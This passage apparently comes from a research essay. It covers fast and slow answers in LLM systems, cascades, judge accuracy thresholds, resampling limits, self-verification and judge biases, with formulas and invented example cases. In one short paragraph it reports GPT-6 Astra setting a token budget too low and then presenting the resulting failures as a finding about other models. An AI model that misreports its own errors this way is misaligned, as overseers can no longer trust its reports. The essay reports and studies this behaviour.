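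The advantage of fast answers on common sense seems to have faded. Kelly and colleagues found that higher effort raised the strict score by an average of 13.8 points on questions about common sense and basic physics, and by 10.7 points on questions about implied meaning. These numbers are rough because there were only seven groups of such questions, but the effect is in the opposite direction from the one Ziabari's group found. "Common sense" may be too broad a category. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with social intent, where the literal reading is usually wrong, and hurt on some physics questions and trick wordings, where the first intuition was sometimes right.

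False recognition still occurs in models running at their highest effort. In 8% of their wrong responses in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model missed a detail that someone had changed and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

Researchers often describe the relation between reasoning length and accuracy as an upside-down U, because some reasoning helps and too much hurts. They disagree about why too much hurts. One explanation is that every step can go wrong. If each step is 99% reliable and nothing corrects a mistake, 50 steps are all correct only about 60% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes the decline to limits on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. It also cites work in which the best length shrinks as models get more capable, so a reasoning budget tuned for one model may not suit the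 next.

Training can make longer reasoning helpful rather than harmful. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's accuracy initially collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

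The slow answer can add the most when the reasoning produces it. If the answer was fixed before the model wrote anything, the reasoning only justifies it, and the slow answer is the same as the fast one. Researchers test this by removing, replacing or cutting short the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

The experiments of Caldarella and colleagues include a version with the reasoning removed. On AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, a model called R1-VL got 79.6% right with no reasoning and 80.3% with it. On MathVerse, which consists of maths problems with figures, it got 26.2% and 52.8%. The reasoning clearly did real work on MathVerse and very little on AI2D. (Equal scores don't prove that the reasoning was empty, since the model might get different questions right in each mode.)

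Another approach is to replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so longer text gives it more computation even if the text is only dots. In a 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues, accuracy fell when dots replaced the reasoning, so the words themselves must have mattered. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) added filler to questions that the model would otherwise have answered at once. Accuracy rose by up to 12.4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and by much less in larger ones. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing in almost every case. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from extra computation, at least in small models.

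Models sometimes work out the correct result step by step and then give a different final answer. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which a model, usually a small one, made a mistake on a simple text procedure. This happened in 42 of them, and a judge that read only the reasoning would have approved those responses.

Models can also reason backwards from the options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes models that, when asked what other people believe or intend, look at the multiple-choice answers and then build a case for one of them. Having the model reach a conclusion before matching it to the options reduced the problem. This seems worth copying in a dual-output system, because slow reasoning that starts from a candidate answer is likely to end up justifying it.

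### When both answers are wrong together

The two answers in a dual-output system usually come from the same weights and the same reading of the question, so their mistakes are probably not independent. *Humanity's First Exam* gives some idea of how strongly such mistakes are related, because every model tried every question six times.

At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 94.9% of the time on a single try, and the chance that at least one of four tries was right was 97.9%. Trying again could therefore fix more than half of its low-effort mistakes. At the highest effort, the corresponding figures were 97.8% and 97.9%. Choosing among the four tries could improve accuracy very little there, because when the model failed, it failed on nearly every try.

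These figures suggest that a perfect judge choosing among four low-effort answers would match one answer at the highest effort. The four answers would use about 56 reasoning tokens in total, compared with 204 for the slow answer. Real judges aren't perfect, and the saving would disappear if the judge also needed reasoning tokens. Still, the comparison means that some of the benefit of a slow answer is consistency, which repeated fast answers can also provide.

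Neither method helps with a mistake the model makes every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict scores came from questions a model missed on all six tries. For object counting, where effort makes almost no difference, I expect the fast and slow answers to share most of their errors, but the published averages don't show this directly.

Using a different model for the slow route helps less than one might hope, because models from competing companies often fail on the same question, as Kelly and colleagues found. In one group of four variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 responses to it were wrong. The other three variants drew only 11 wrong responses in total. A judge that received two of these models' answers to the difficult variant would usually have had to choose between two wrong answers. If the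 answers matched, the judge would have had no sign that they were wrong.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces diverse attempts that can be evaluated reliably. Longer reasoning by the same model adds little diversity compared with a slow route that works in a different way. In the SOFAI planning experiments, the cascade of a language model and the conventional planner FastDownward solved more problems than either did alone. This was possible only because each solved problems the other missed and a simulator could check whether the language model's plans worked.

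## How accurate must the judge be for selection to pay?

How much a judge helps depends on how common split questions are and which answer is right on them. Every question falls into one of four groups, and the table gives the size of each in two invented cases.

| | Symbol | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | a | 68% | 60% |
| Only the slow answer right | b | 22% | 12% |
| Only the fast answer right | c | 2% | 8% |
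| Neither right | d | 8% | 20% |
| Accuracy with the fast answer every time | a + c | 70% | 68% |
| Accuracy with the slow answer every time | a + b | 90% | 72% |
| Accuracy with a perfect judge | a + b + c | 92% | 80% |

In parallel selection, the system is right on group a and wrong on group d whichever answer the judge picks. If the judge picks correctly on a share j of the split questions, then:

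accuracy = a + j(b + c)

Using the slow answer every time gives a + b, so the judge improves on that only if:

j > b / (b + c)

In Case 1, j must exceed 0.22/0.24, or 91.7%. A judge that is right on 80% of split questions lowers accuracy to 87.2%, 2.8 points worse than having no judge. In Case 2, the threshold is only 60%, and the same judge raises accuracy from 72% to 76%.

A judge that always picked the slow answer would be right on b/(b + c) of the split questions. In Case 1 that is 91.7%, so a judge that scores 80% there does worse than always picking the slow answer. The better the slow answer is compared with the fast one, the harder it is for a judge to improve on this baseline.

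The threshold depends on both b and c, but the average accuracies of the two answers give only the difference, b − c. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the same decisions. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before answering, got 81.1% right and GPT-6 Luna, a fast model, got 71.2%, so b − c is about 9.9 points. If Luna alone is right on 2% of questions, a judge must get 86% of the split questions right. If Luna alone is right on 10%, the judge needs only 67%.

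To estimate the threshold, a developer has to collect both answers to many labelled questions. In Case 1, a sample of 500 would contain only about ten questions on which only the fast answer is right, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from 86% to 95%.

### What a cascade gains and what it saves

Suppose the judge in a cascade accepts right fast answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, whether or not the slow answer would be right. The system is then right on all of group a, on the part of group c that the judge accepts and on the part of group b that it rejects:

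accuracy = a + tc + (1 − f)b

The share of questions that need a slow answer is:

r = (1 − t)(a + c) + (1 − f)(b + d)

With t at 0.9 and f at 0.2, accuracy in Case 1 is 87.4%, and 31% of questions need the slow answer. In Case 2, accuracy is 76.8%, and 32% of questions need it.

The cascade is more accurate than the slow answer alone when tc is greater than fb, or:

t / f > b / c

This judge is 4.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Case 2 requires a ratio above 1.5, but Case 1 requires more than 11. A stricter judge, with t at 0.5 and f at 0.02, could reach that. Accuracy in Case 1 would then be 90.6%, slightly better than the slow answer's 90%, but 64% of questions would now need the slow answer. Even a perfect judge could add only two points, so the reason to build a cascade in Case 1 is to save money.

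The average cost per question is:

cost = C(fast) + C(judge) + r × C(slow)

The Skywork model uses an average of 263 tokens for a fast answer and 1,272 for a slow one. In Case 1, the first judge's cascade therefore uses 657 tokens per question, plus whatever the judge uses. This saves money over always giving the slow answer if the judge uses fewer than 615 tokens, but the system makes one extra mistake in about every 38 questions. If the judge uses almost no tokens, the operator saves about 23,600 tokens for each extra mistake, or 24 cents at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. That might be worthwhile for film recommendations but far too little to justify extra mistakes in drug doses.

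The saving grows with the price gap between the two models. In the *System1-Arena* tests, Opus 5.5 cost about 70 times as much as a fast language model. At that ratio, sending 31% of questions to the slow model cuts the bill by about 68%, before the cost of the judge. Parallel selection doesn't offer this saving, so only a gain in accuracy can justify its cost.

Real judges can have a much higher f than 0.2. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o mini check answers to GSM8K maths problems without the answer key. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters, but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. They attribute this to better models making subtler mistakes. Improving the fast model can therefore make its wrong answers harder for the judge to detect.

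On harder maths problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4.1 as judge cut f from 0.42 to about 0.05. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the fast answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the right ones. Rajput and colleagues conclude that the cost of a better judge cancels the saving. That depends on what each check costs. The cascade still avoids 54% of the slow answers, and checking may be much cheaper than answering if the judge only has to write "accept" or "reject".

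An operator can't measure f from the judge's own verdicts, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts looks the same as a right one. In one experiment, which also retrained the fast model between rounds, the verdicts implied an error rate of about 3% throughout, but the rate measured against the answer key was between 14% and 32%.

### When a confidence threshold is enough

Most cascades accept the fast answer if its score is above a threshold. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an influential early example built from commercial language models. In one task, the models classified what a news headline implied for the price of gold. A small trained model scored each answer from 0 to 1. The system accepted an answer from GPT-J, the cheapest model in the cascade, if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and then GPT-4 if J1-L's answer also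 scored too low.

This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. The improvement was possible because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6% of the headlines, so c was about 0.06 for that pair. However, the scoring model had trained on labelled headlines from the same dataset, and a judge of open-ended questions rarely has such closely matched training data.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out what an ideal judge would do. It would call for the slow answer when:

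P(slow answer right) − P(fast answer right) > k

Here k is the gain in accuracy needed to justify the slow answer. A confidence threshold depends only on the probability that the fast answer is right. Suppose the fast answer to one question is 50% likely to be right and the slow one 90%, while for another question both are at 30%. A threshold of 40% would send only the second question to the slow route, where accuracy would not improve, whereas the ideal judge would send only the first.

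A confidence threshold is enough when ranking questions by the fast answer's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the slow answer. This happens, for example, if the slow answer is equally likely to be right on every question. If the slow answer's chance is 90% and k is 0.05, the ideal rule is to accept any fast answer at least 85% likely to be right.

A confidence threshold works poorly when the slow model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with a larger model trained mostly on pictures of dogs. The threshold sent the larger model any picture the first was unsure about, whether or not it showed a dog. A small network did better when trained to predict, from the first model's output, whether the second was likely to improve on it. Learned rules also helped when some training labels were random or the test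 data had a different mix of classes. They brought little benefit when both models were generalists, and one learned rule overfitted its training data.

Those experiments were all on images. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested similar learned rules on language models, using five benchmarks. Plain confidence was nearly as good as anything else tested. The best rule trained to predict the benefit of the slow answer beat the best plain confidence score by 0.2 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks and did slightly worse on the other two.

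On average, two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, and allowing more models added at most 0.43 points. The averages cover budgets from the cost of the cheapest model to that of the most accurate one. Nearly all of these budgets are too small to use the most accurate model for every question, so the gains don't show that a cascade is better than that model.

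Bouchard also shows that a judge can be good at spotting wrong fast answers and still be of little use, because hard questions tend to make both answers wrong. In Case 1, the fast answer is wrong on 30% of questions, and the slow answer would correct it on 22%. A judge with an f of 0.2 accepts wrong answers to 6% of all questions. If it rejects every wrong answer that the slow route can't correct, the slow route would have corrected all the wrong answers it accepts. Accuracy is then 85.8% instead of 87.4%, although t, f and the cost are the same.

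A formula from the same paper measures this effect. It uses AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Let F and S be the accuracies of the fast and slow answers. Let A(fast) and A(slow) be how well the judge's one score, which it gives to the fast answer, separates right from wrong answers of each kind. The gain over choosing the same number of questions at random, averaged over all possible numbers, is:

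gain = F(1 − F)(A(fast) − 0.5) − S(1 − S)(A(slow) − 0.5)

In Case 1, with A(fast) at 0.8, the first term is 6.3 points. If the score reflects only whether the fast answer is right, A(slow) is about 0.67 and the gain is 4.8 points. If the score predicts the slow answer's mistakes equally well, the gain is 3.6 points. In a simulation on MATH, a set of competition problems, A(fast) stayed at 0.90 while the score depended increasingly on shared difficulty. The gain fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, which is worse than choosing at random.

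*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) treats routers and cascades as versions of the same calculation. The system estimates the quality of each option's result, subtracts a penalty for cost and picks the option with the highest total. A router does this once, while a cascade repeats it after each answer, with better estimates. Generating the fast answer first is therefore worthwhile only if seeing it reveals much more than the question did.

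Dekoninck and colleagues' tests on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs for models to fix, show that even a perfect judge may not be enough. The judge ran the benchmark's own tests, so its verdicts were always correct. With ten models, an ordinary threshold cascade scored 38.5 on a measure that averages quality over different budgets, and a router scored 40.5. The judge only passed or failed each fix, so the threshold could either accept every fix or accept only correct ones, whatever the cost. A cascade that also estimated whether the next models would succeed scored 53.2. On tasks without a reliable way to estimate quality, the researchers' combined method beat the alternatives by at most about 1.2 points.

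An operator also can't tell from a threshold how many mistakes to expect. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the threshold with a set of candidate answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The system accepts an answer only if the set contains no others. Such guarantees generally hold only if new questions resemble the calibration questions.

### The limit on trying again

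If the judge rejects an answer, the operator can ask the same cheap model again until the judge accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that this has a limit that no amount of computation can overcome. If each attempt is right with probability p, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts isn't in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that the judge accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for n attempts when the system picks at random among the accepted answers:

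accuracy = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of attempts the judge accepts. The table uses p = 0.3 and, again, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

| Attempts | At least one attempt is right | System gives a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 65.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 65.9% |

A model that is right more than 65.9% of the time on its first attempt would beat this system, however many attempts the system made. Stroebl and colleagues found such cases in programming, where some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. Their judge was a benchmark's original tests, and they used a much larger set to check which accepted programs worked. One faulty program, meant to pick the positive numbers from a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the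 original tests contained only whole numbers.

They also found that a larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. This is compatible with judges accepting more of a stronger model's mistakes, because the first rate is a share of accepted programs and the second is a share of wrong ones. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and the judge accepts 12% of its mistakes, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 55% of its mistakes. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both (t = 0.9), about 24% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 6% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though the judge accepts a larger fraction of them.

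Real questions also vary in difficulty, which makes repeated attempts less useful than they appear in the table. The model solves the easy ones early, and the later attempts go to hard ones, on which an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. The best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free computation. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, it was zero. Their evidence comes only from programming, with tests written by people, and the best number was much higher for some models when mistakes did less harm.

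The limit matters less for a system that produces only two answers. In the example above, the judge's false acceptances lower accuracy by 3.8 points after two attempts and by 30 points after ten. The limit also changes if the judge picks the answer with the highest score instead of accepting any that passes. Iyengar shows that accuracy then depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are right, and they may be right more or less often than accepted answers in general. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof has no such limit.

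Adding more judges may not help, because they often make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote would accept all of these. Voting makes accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Iyengar found that this happened on MATH-500 but not on the science questions in GPQA.

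Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, studied systems that accept an answer only if it passes every check. In a simulation, assuming that the checks were independent underestimated the failure rate by a factor of 20 with five checks and about 3,000 with ten. Han recommends using a different family of models or a different source of evidence for the checks, which should help more than adding more checks of the same kind.

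### Predicting the judge's score before answering

Running the judge also costs money, so a model might save the cost of both the answer and the check by predicting its grade first. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict, before answering a question, whether a judge would grade their response "great", "ok" or "bad". The title stands for Reason-Predict-Reason-Answer, in which the model reasons before predicting and again before answering. A model could then act as a router by passing the question to a larger model when it predicts a bad grade.

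The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which compared all the models' responses to a question and received the reference answer if there was one. Without help, the smaller models typically predicted their grades no better than chance, and the reasoning models often did better. The researchers then tried adding a "report card" to the prompt, which listed the grade that the model received most often on each of five datasets. They also trained four small models on the judge's past grades. Averaged over the datasets, training raised prediction accuracy by 52 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B, 24 for the 3B version and 7 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by 2 for MobileLLM 0.9B. The trained models predicted the grade without reasoning first.

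These gains may be a poor measure of how well the models would route questions. If a small model gets a "bad" grade on 90% of competition maths problems, it can predict its grades on them with 90% accuracy by recognising the type of problem and always predicting "bad". It would then send every such problem to the larger model, including the 10% that it could have answered well. Ashley and colleagues note that the predictions were best for the smaller models, whose grades varied least, which fits this explanation.

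The method also predicts only how good the fast answer will be, while the ideal rule depends on how much better the slow answer would be. A model could correctly predict a bad grade and still send the question to a larger model that can't answer it either. Ashley and colleagues did not test a complete routing system, so it is still unknown how much accuracy or money their predictions would save.

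## Can a language model judge its own answers?

The simplest judge to set up is the model that wrote the answers. The operator already has it and needs no labelled data to train it. The operator hopes that checking an answer is easier than producing one, as it is with Sudoku. Filling in the grid may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking for repeated numbers in the rows, columns and boxes. But someone who never learned the year of a minor treaty can't tell whether "1743" is right by looking at it.

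### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage of checking by how much accuracy improves when a system keeps only the answers its judge approves:

gap = accuracy of approved answers − accuracy of all answers

In the earlier example, the model is right 30% of the time and 65.9% of the answers its judge approves are right, so the generation-verification gap is 35.9 points. A judge that approves answers at random has a gap of zero.

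Song and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each question and then score them. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles (four squares by four), Qwen-2 72B got 8.8% of its attempts right. Counting only the attempts it approved raised accuracy by 17.0 points, to 25.8%. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the model would have been about 3.6 times as likely to approve a right grid as a wrong one. For the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer, the gain was close to zero. A computer program can easily check a Sudoku grid, but these models apparently couldn't do it reliably. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included plenty of examples of checking maths, but not of checking Sudoku.

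On 3,610 trivia questions, the same 72-billion-parameter model answered 41.5% correctly, and discarding the answers it doubted changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. Song and colleagues concluded that this kind of filtering doesn't significantly improve answers to factual questions, because a model can check only the facts it has learned, which it can already state.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. After each round of training, they asked the models for the fact directly ("What is the cure?") and asked whether a proposed answer was correct. Every model learned to recognise the right answer before it could produce it. More training usually closed this gap, but later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to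 state the old facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the most obscure facts. They could recognise but not state somewhat better-known facts, and they could do both for facts that many web pages repeat. Checking from memory therefore helps most with moderately obscure facts.

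The two studies also used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues wrote theirs, whereas Song's models had to reject their own mistakes, which are by definition answers the model finds plausible. It is harder to reject "London" as the capital of France than "Banana". A model in a dual-output system also judges its own fast answer, so Song's smaller gap is probably the better guide.

Facts that change cause a separate problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. If a fast answer came from memory and a slow one from a search, a judge with this flaw could approve both, and a cascade would stop at the outdated fast answer.

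### Early experiments

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They took the probability that the model gave to "true" as its estimate of being right. Large models' estimates were fairly well calibrated, and they improved when the model saw several of its other attempts before judging one. This favours parallel selection, where the judge always sees a rival answer. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This worked too, but the estimates were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

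A model that estimates its confidence well may still revise its answers badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) used three prompts in a row to have a model answer a question, look for problems in its answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported large improvements from self-correction, but they had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also found improvements when they used the key.

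*Self-[In]Correct* (Jiang et al., 2024) tested selection, which is closer to what a judge does. A model wrote several answers to a question, then chose one from a list of them. If checking an answer is easier than producing one, the chosen answers should be right more often than the model's average answer. The models weren't reliably better at choosing than at answering.

Song's results from the same year are less bleak. Medium and large models improved slightly on maths when they wrote out their reasoning before scoring each answer. In one set of tests, three ways of checking each raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three raised it by 3.7 points. The checks overlapped less than one might expect, given that a single model carried out all of them.

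### What changed when models learned to reason

The models in these early experiments had not had the reinforcement learning used to train today's reasoning models. That training rewards a model for right answers, so it can also reward noticing mistakes along the way. The Thinker task rewards correct verdicts directly.

The essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* reviews research on how models monitor their own thinking and describes evidence on both sides of this question. *Double-Checker* (2025) found that reasoning models often wrote uninformative critiques of their own work and repeated the same error. A modest amount of training on critiques, combined with structured rounds of revision, greatly improved their results on hard maths problems. In *Socratic Self-Refine* (2025), the model splits its solution into small questions and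 answers and checks each one. This beat ordinary chain of thought and a simpler form of self-revision, even with GPT-5. It is therefore no longer true, at least in mathematics, that models can never correct their reasoning without outside help.

Judging and revising its own answers can take a model a great deal of computation. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) had a model repeatedly criticise its last attempt and try again, then took a vote among the final attempts. This solved some problems that an ordinary vote among separate attempts did not, which is a fairer comparison than one with a single attempt. However, it used millions of tokens on one problem, which is far too many for a cascade that only needs to decide whether to replace a fast answer.

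Reasoning training doesn't improve every kind of self-assessment. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions that had no answer or left out necessary information, and those trained to reason were often worse than others at declining to answer. Some included doubts in their reasoning but gave a confident final answer, so a judge that saw only the answer would have missed the doubts. Another study compared the reasoning of 18 models with that of people thinking aloud about the same problems. The models often rechecked claims they had already verified, much as the Thinker models did.

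### The self-correction blind spot

A model may miss an error because it can't recognise it, or because it doesn't look for errors in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, which the model must continue. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own response, it can recognise the error but fails to apply that ability to its own text. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot.

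The 14 models in the main test, none of them trained to reason, had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to how rarely people publish texts in which they make a mistake and then correct it, which leaves models few examples to imitate. Reasoning models learn to write such corrections during reinforcement learning, which may be why "Wait" is so common in their output.

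A dual-output system can easily help the model recognise errors in its fast answer by presenting that answer as someone else's work in a new conversation, instead of asking the model to continue from it. This doesn't work for errors that the model can't recognise in any context.

### One model as assistant and critic

In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (2025), Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues have a model play two roles in a single response. The model first writes a draft as a helpful assistant. Then, as a critic, it examines the draft and gives the final answer, which may be the draft unchanged. The researchers tried four critics on six models. Three of the critics had detailed instructions based on law, ethics or psychology, and the fourth was told only to reflect on the draft.

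The psychological critic looks for overconfidence and mental shortcuts. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of all six models by 1.7 to 6.1 points. On 1,100 questions that test for social bias, three models improved by less than a point, and the other three got worse. Gemma 27B had both the largest gain and the largest loss.

| Gemma 27B with the psychological critic | Misconceptions | Social bias |
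|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the draft | 67.1% | 90.0% |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 75 of 269 (28%) | 59 of 110 (54%) |
| Right drafts spoiled | 25 of 548 (5%) | 126 of 990 (13%) |
| Accuracy of the final answer | 73.2% | 83.9% |

Li-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to excessive scepticism. In one question, a neighbour with poor eyesight is unemployed and a neighbour with glasses is an engineer at a technology company. Asked who works as a developer, the assistant chose the engineer. The critic wrote that not every engineer is a developer and changed the answer to "Cannot be determined". The critic made 126 right answers wrong, 122 of them by changing the answer to "Cannot be determined".

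Scepticism explains only part of the contrast between the two tests. On the bias questions, the critic corrected a larger share of the wrong drafts than it did on the misconceptions, and accuracy still fell, because there were nine right drafts for every wrong one. If p is the accuracy of the draft, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × share of wrong drafts corrected − p × share of right drafts spoiled

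If the critic corrected and spoiled drafts at the rates in the misconceptions column but 90% of the drafts were right, accuracy would fall by about 1.3 points instead of rising by 6.1. At the rates in the bias column, with 67.1% of the drafts right, accuracy would rise by about 9 points. A self-critic can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one while correcting and spoiling drafts at the same rates. In Huang's experiment, GPT-4's first answers were 95.5% right, so a critic would have to correct wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to keep accuracy from falling.

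Checking a fact from memory can also replace a right answer with a wrong one if the memory is false, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The question asks for the most recent US president who was never *Time* magazine's Person of the Year. The assistant answered Gerald Ford. The critic changed the answer to Donald Trump, on the grounds that Ford had been Person of the Year in 1974. The critic's explanation sounded careful, and Li-Chen and colleagues present the change as a successful correction. But the 1974 choice was King Faisal of Saudi Arabia. Ford was never chosen, and Trump was chosen in 2016, so the assistant's original answer was right.

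The critics were more consistently useful against harmful requests. On 480 such requests, every critic reduced the share of harmful responses in every model. For DeepSeek-V3 with the ethical critic, the share fell from 73% of drafts to 9% of final answers. That drop is misleading, because only 32% of the same model's drafts were harmful with the simple critic. All the instructions are in one prompt, so the model may write a more careless draft when the prompt says an ethical critic will follow. The final answers are a better comparison, and 9% of them were harmful with the ethical critic, against 26% with the simple one. An operator who copied this design could not safely use the drafts as fast answers.

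### Preference for its own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good or better work by others. Measuring it requires comparing how often the judge picks its own answer with how often that answer is better according to people or an answer key, because a strong model's answers may really be better. If the judge picks its own answer in 75% of comparisons, and that answer is better by this standard in 60%, the self-preference is 15 percentage points.

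When a model judges between a fast and a slow answer that it wrote itself, a general preference for its own work gives neither an advantage. Self-preference matters when the answers come from different models. A small model that judges between its own fast answer and a large model's slow one may choose its own too often. In a cascade, it may accept too many of its own wrong answers.

High marks alone aren't evidence of this preference. When Song's models rated their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. A judge that scores every answer too high could still rank them correctly, and the operator could raise the threshold. But if right and wrong answers both get 10, no threshold can separate them.

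Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories and found that they only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. But the judge's character did change the scores it gave to identical stories, so changing a judge's personality could change which answers a system uses even if its knowledge stayed the same.

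A model may also be a poor judge of work it can't do well itself. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index.

A judge that picks its own answer over a better one by a person may be favouring its own work, or it may be failing to recognise what makes the person's answer better. One way to find out is to have it compare the person's answer with one from a different model that is similar to its own. If it prefers that answer too, the problem is its standards or a preference for text written by AI, and a different model might make the same choice as judge.

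A model can miss a flaw in its own work. In Epoch's earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra had all the information it needed to spot the mistake, but it reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

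However, language models can evidently recognise some kinds of better work that they can't produce. Davidson and colleagues cite work in which models preferred the output of stronger models to their own. They also distinguish facts and computations from aesthetic judgement, where people can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

### Favour for longer answers

Length bias is a particular danger in a dual-output system because the slow answer is usually longer. A judge that favors long answers will tend to pick the slow one whether or not it is better.

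Recent models still seem to have this bias. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, reports on a study led by the University of Cambridge in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate essays. All three gave higher marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. Good students may also write longer essays, so this pattern doesn't prove bias by itself. But the models put only about half of the essays in the same degree class as the human examiners did, and they marked down the best essays and marked up the weakest. They gave almost the same mark when they marked an essay again, which shows that consistent marks aren't necessarily accurate.

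A cleaner test is to pad an answer with text that adds nothing and see whether its score rises. For a dual-output system, the most useful measurement is the judge's accuracy on questions where only the slow answer is right and, separately, on questions where only the fast one is. A single average can hide the problem. The table uses the two invented cases from the calculation of how accurate a judge must be. In Case 1, only the slow answer is right on 22% of questions and only the fast one on 2%. In Case 2, the figures are 12% and 8%.

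| Judge | Right when only the slow answer is right | Right when only the fast answer is right | System accuracy, Case 1 | System accuracy, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer (slow) answer | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| Leans towards the longer answer | 95% | 40% | 89.7% | 74.6% |
| Ignores length | 85% | 70% | 88.1% | 75.8% |

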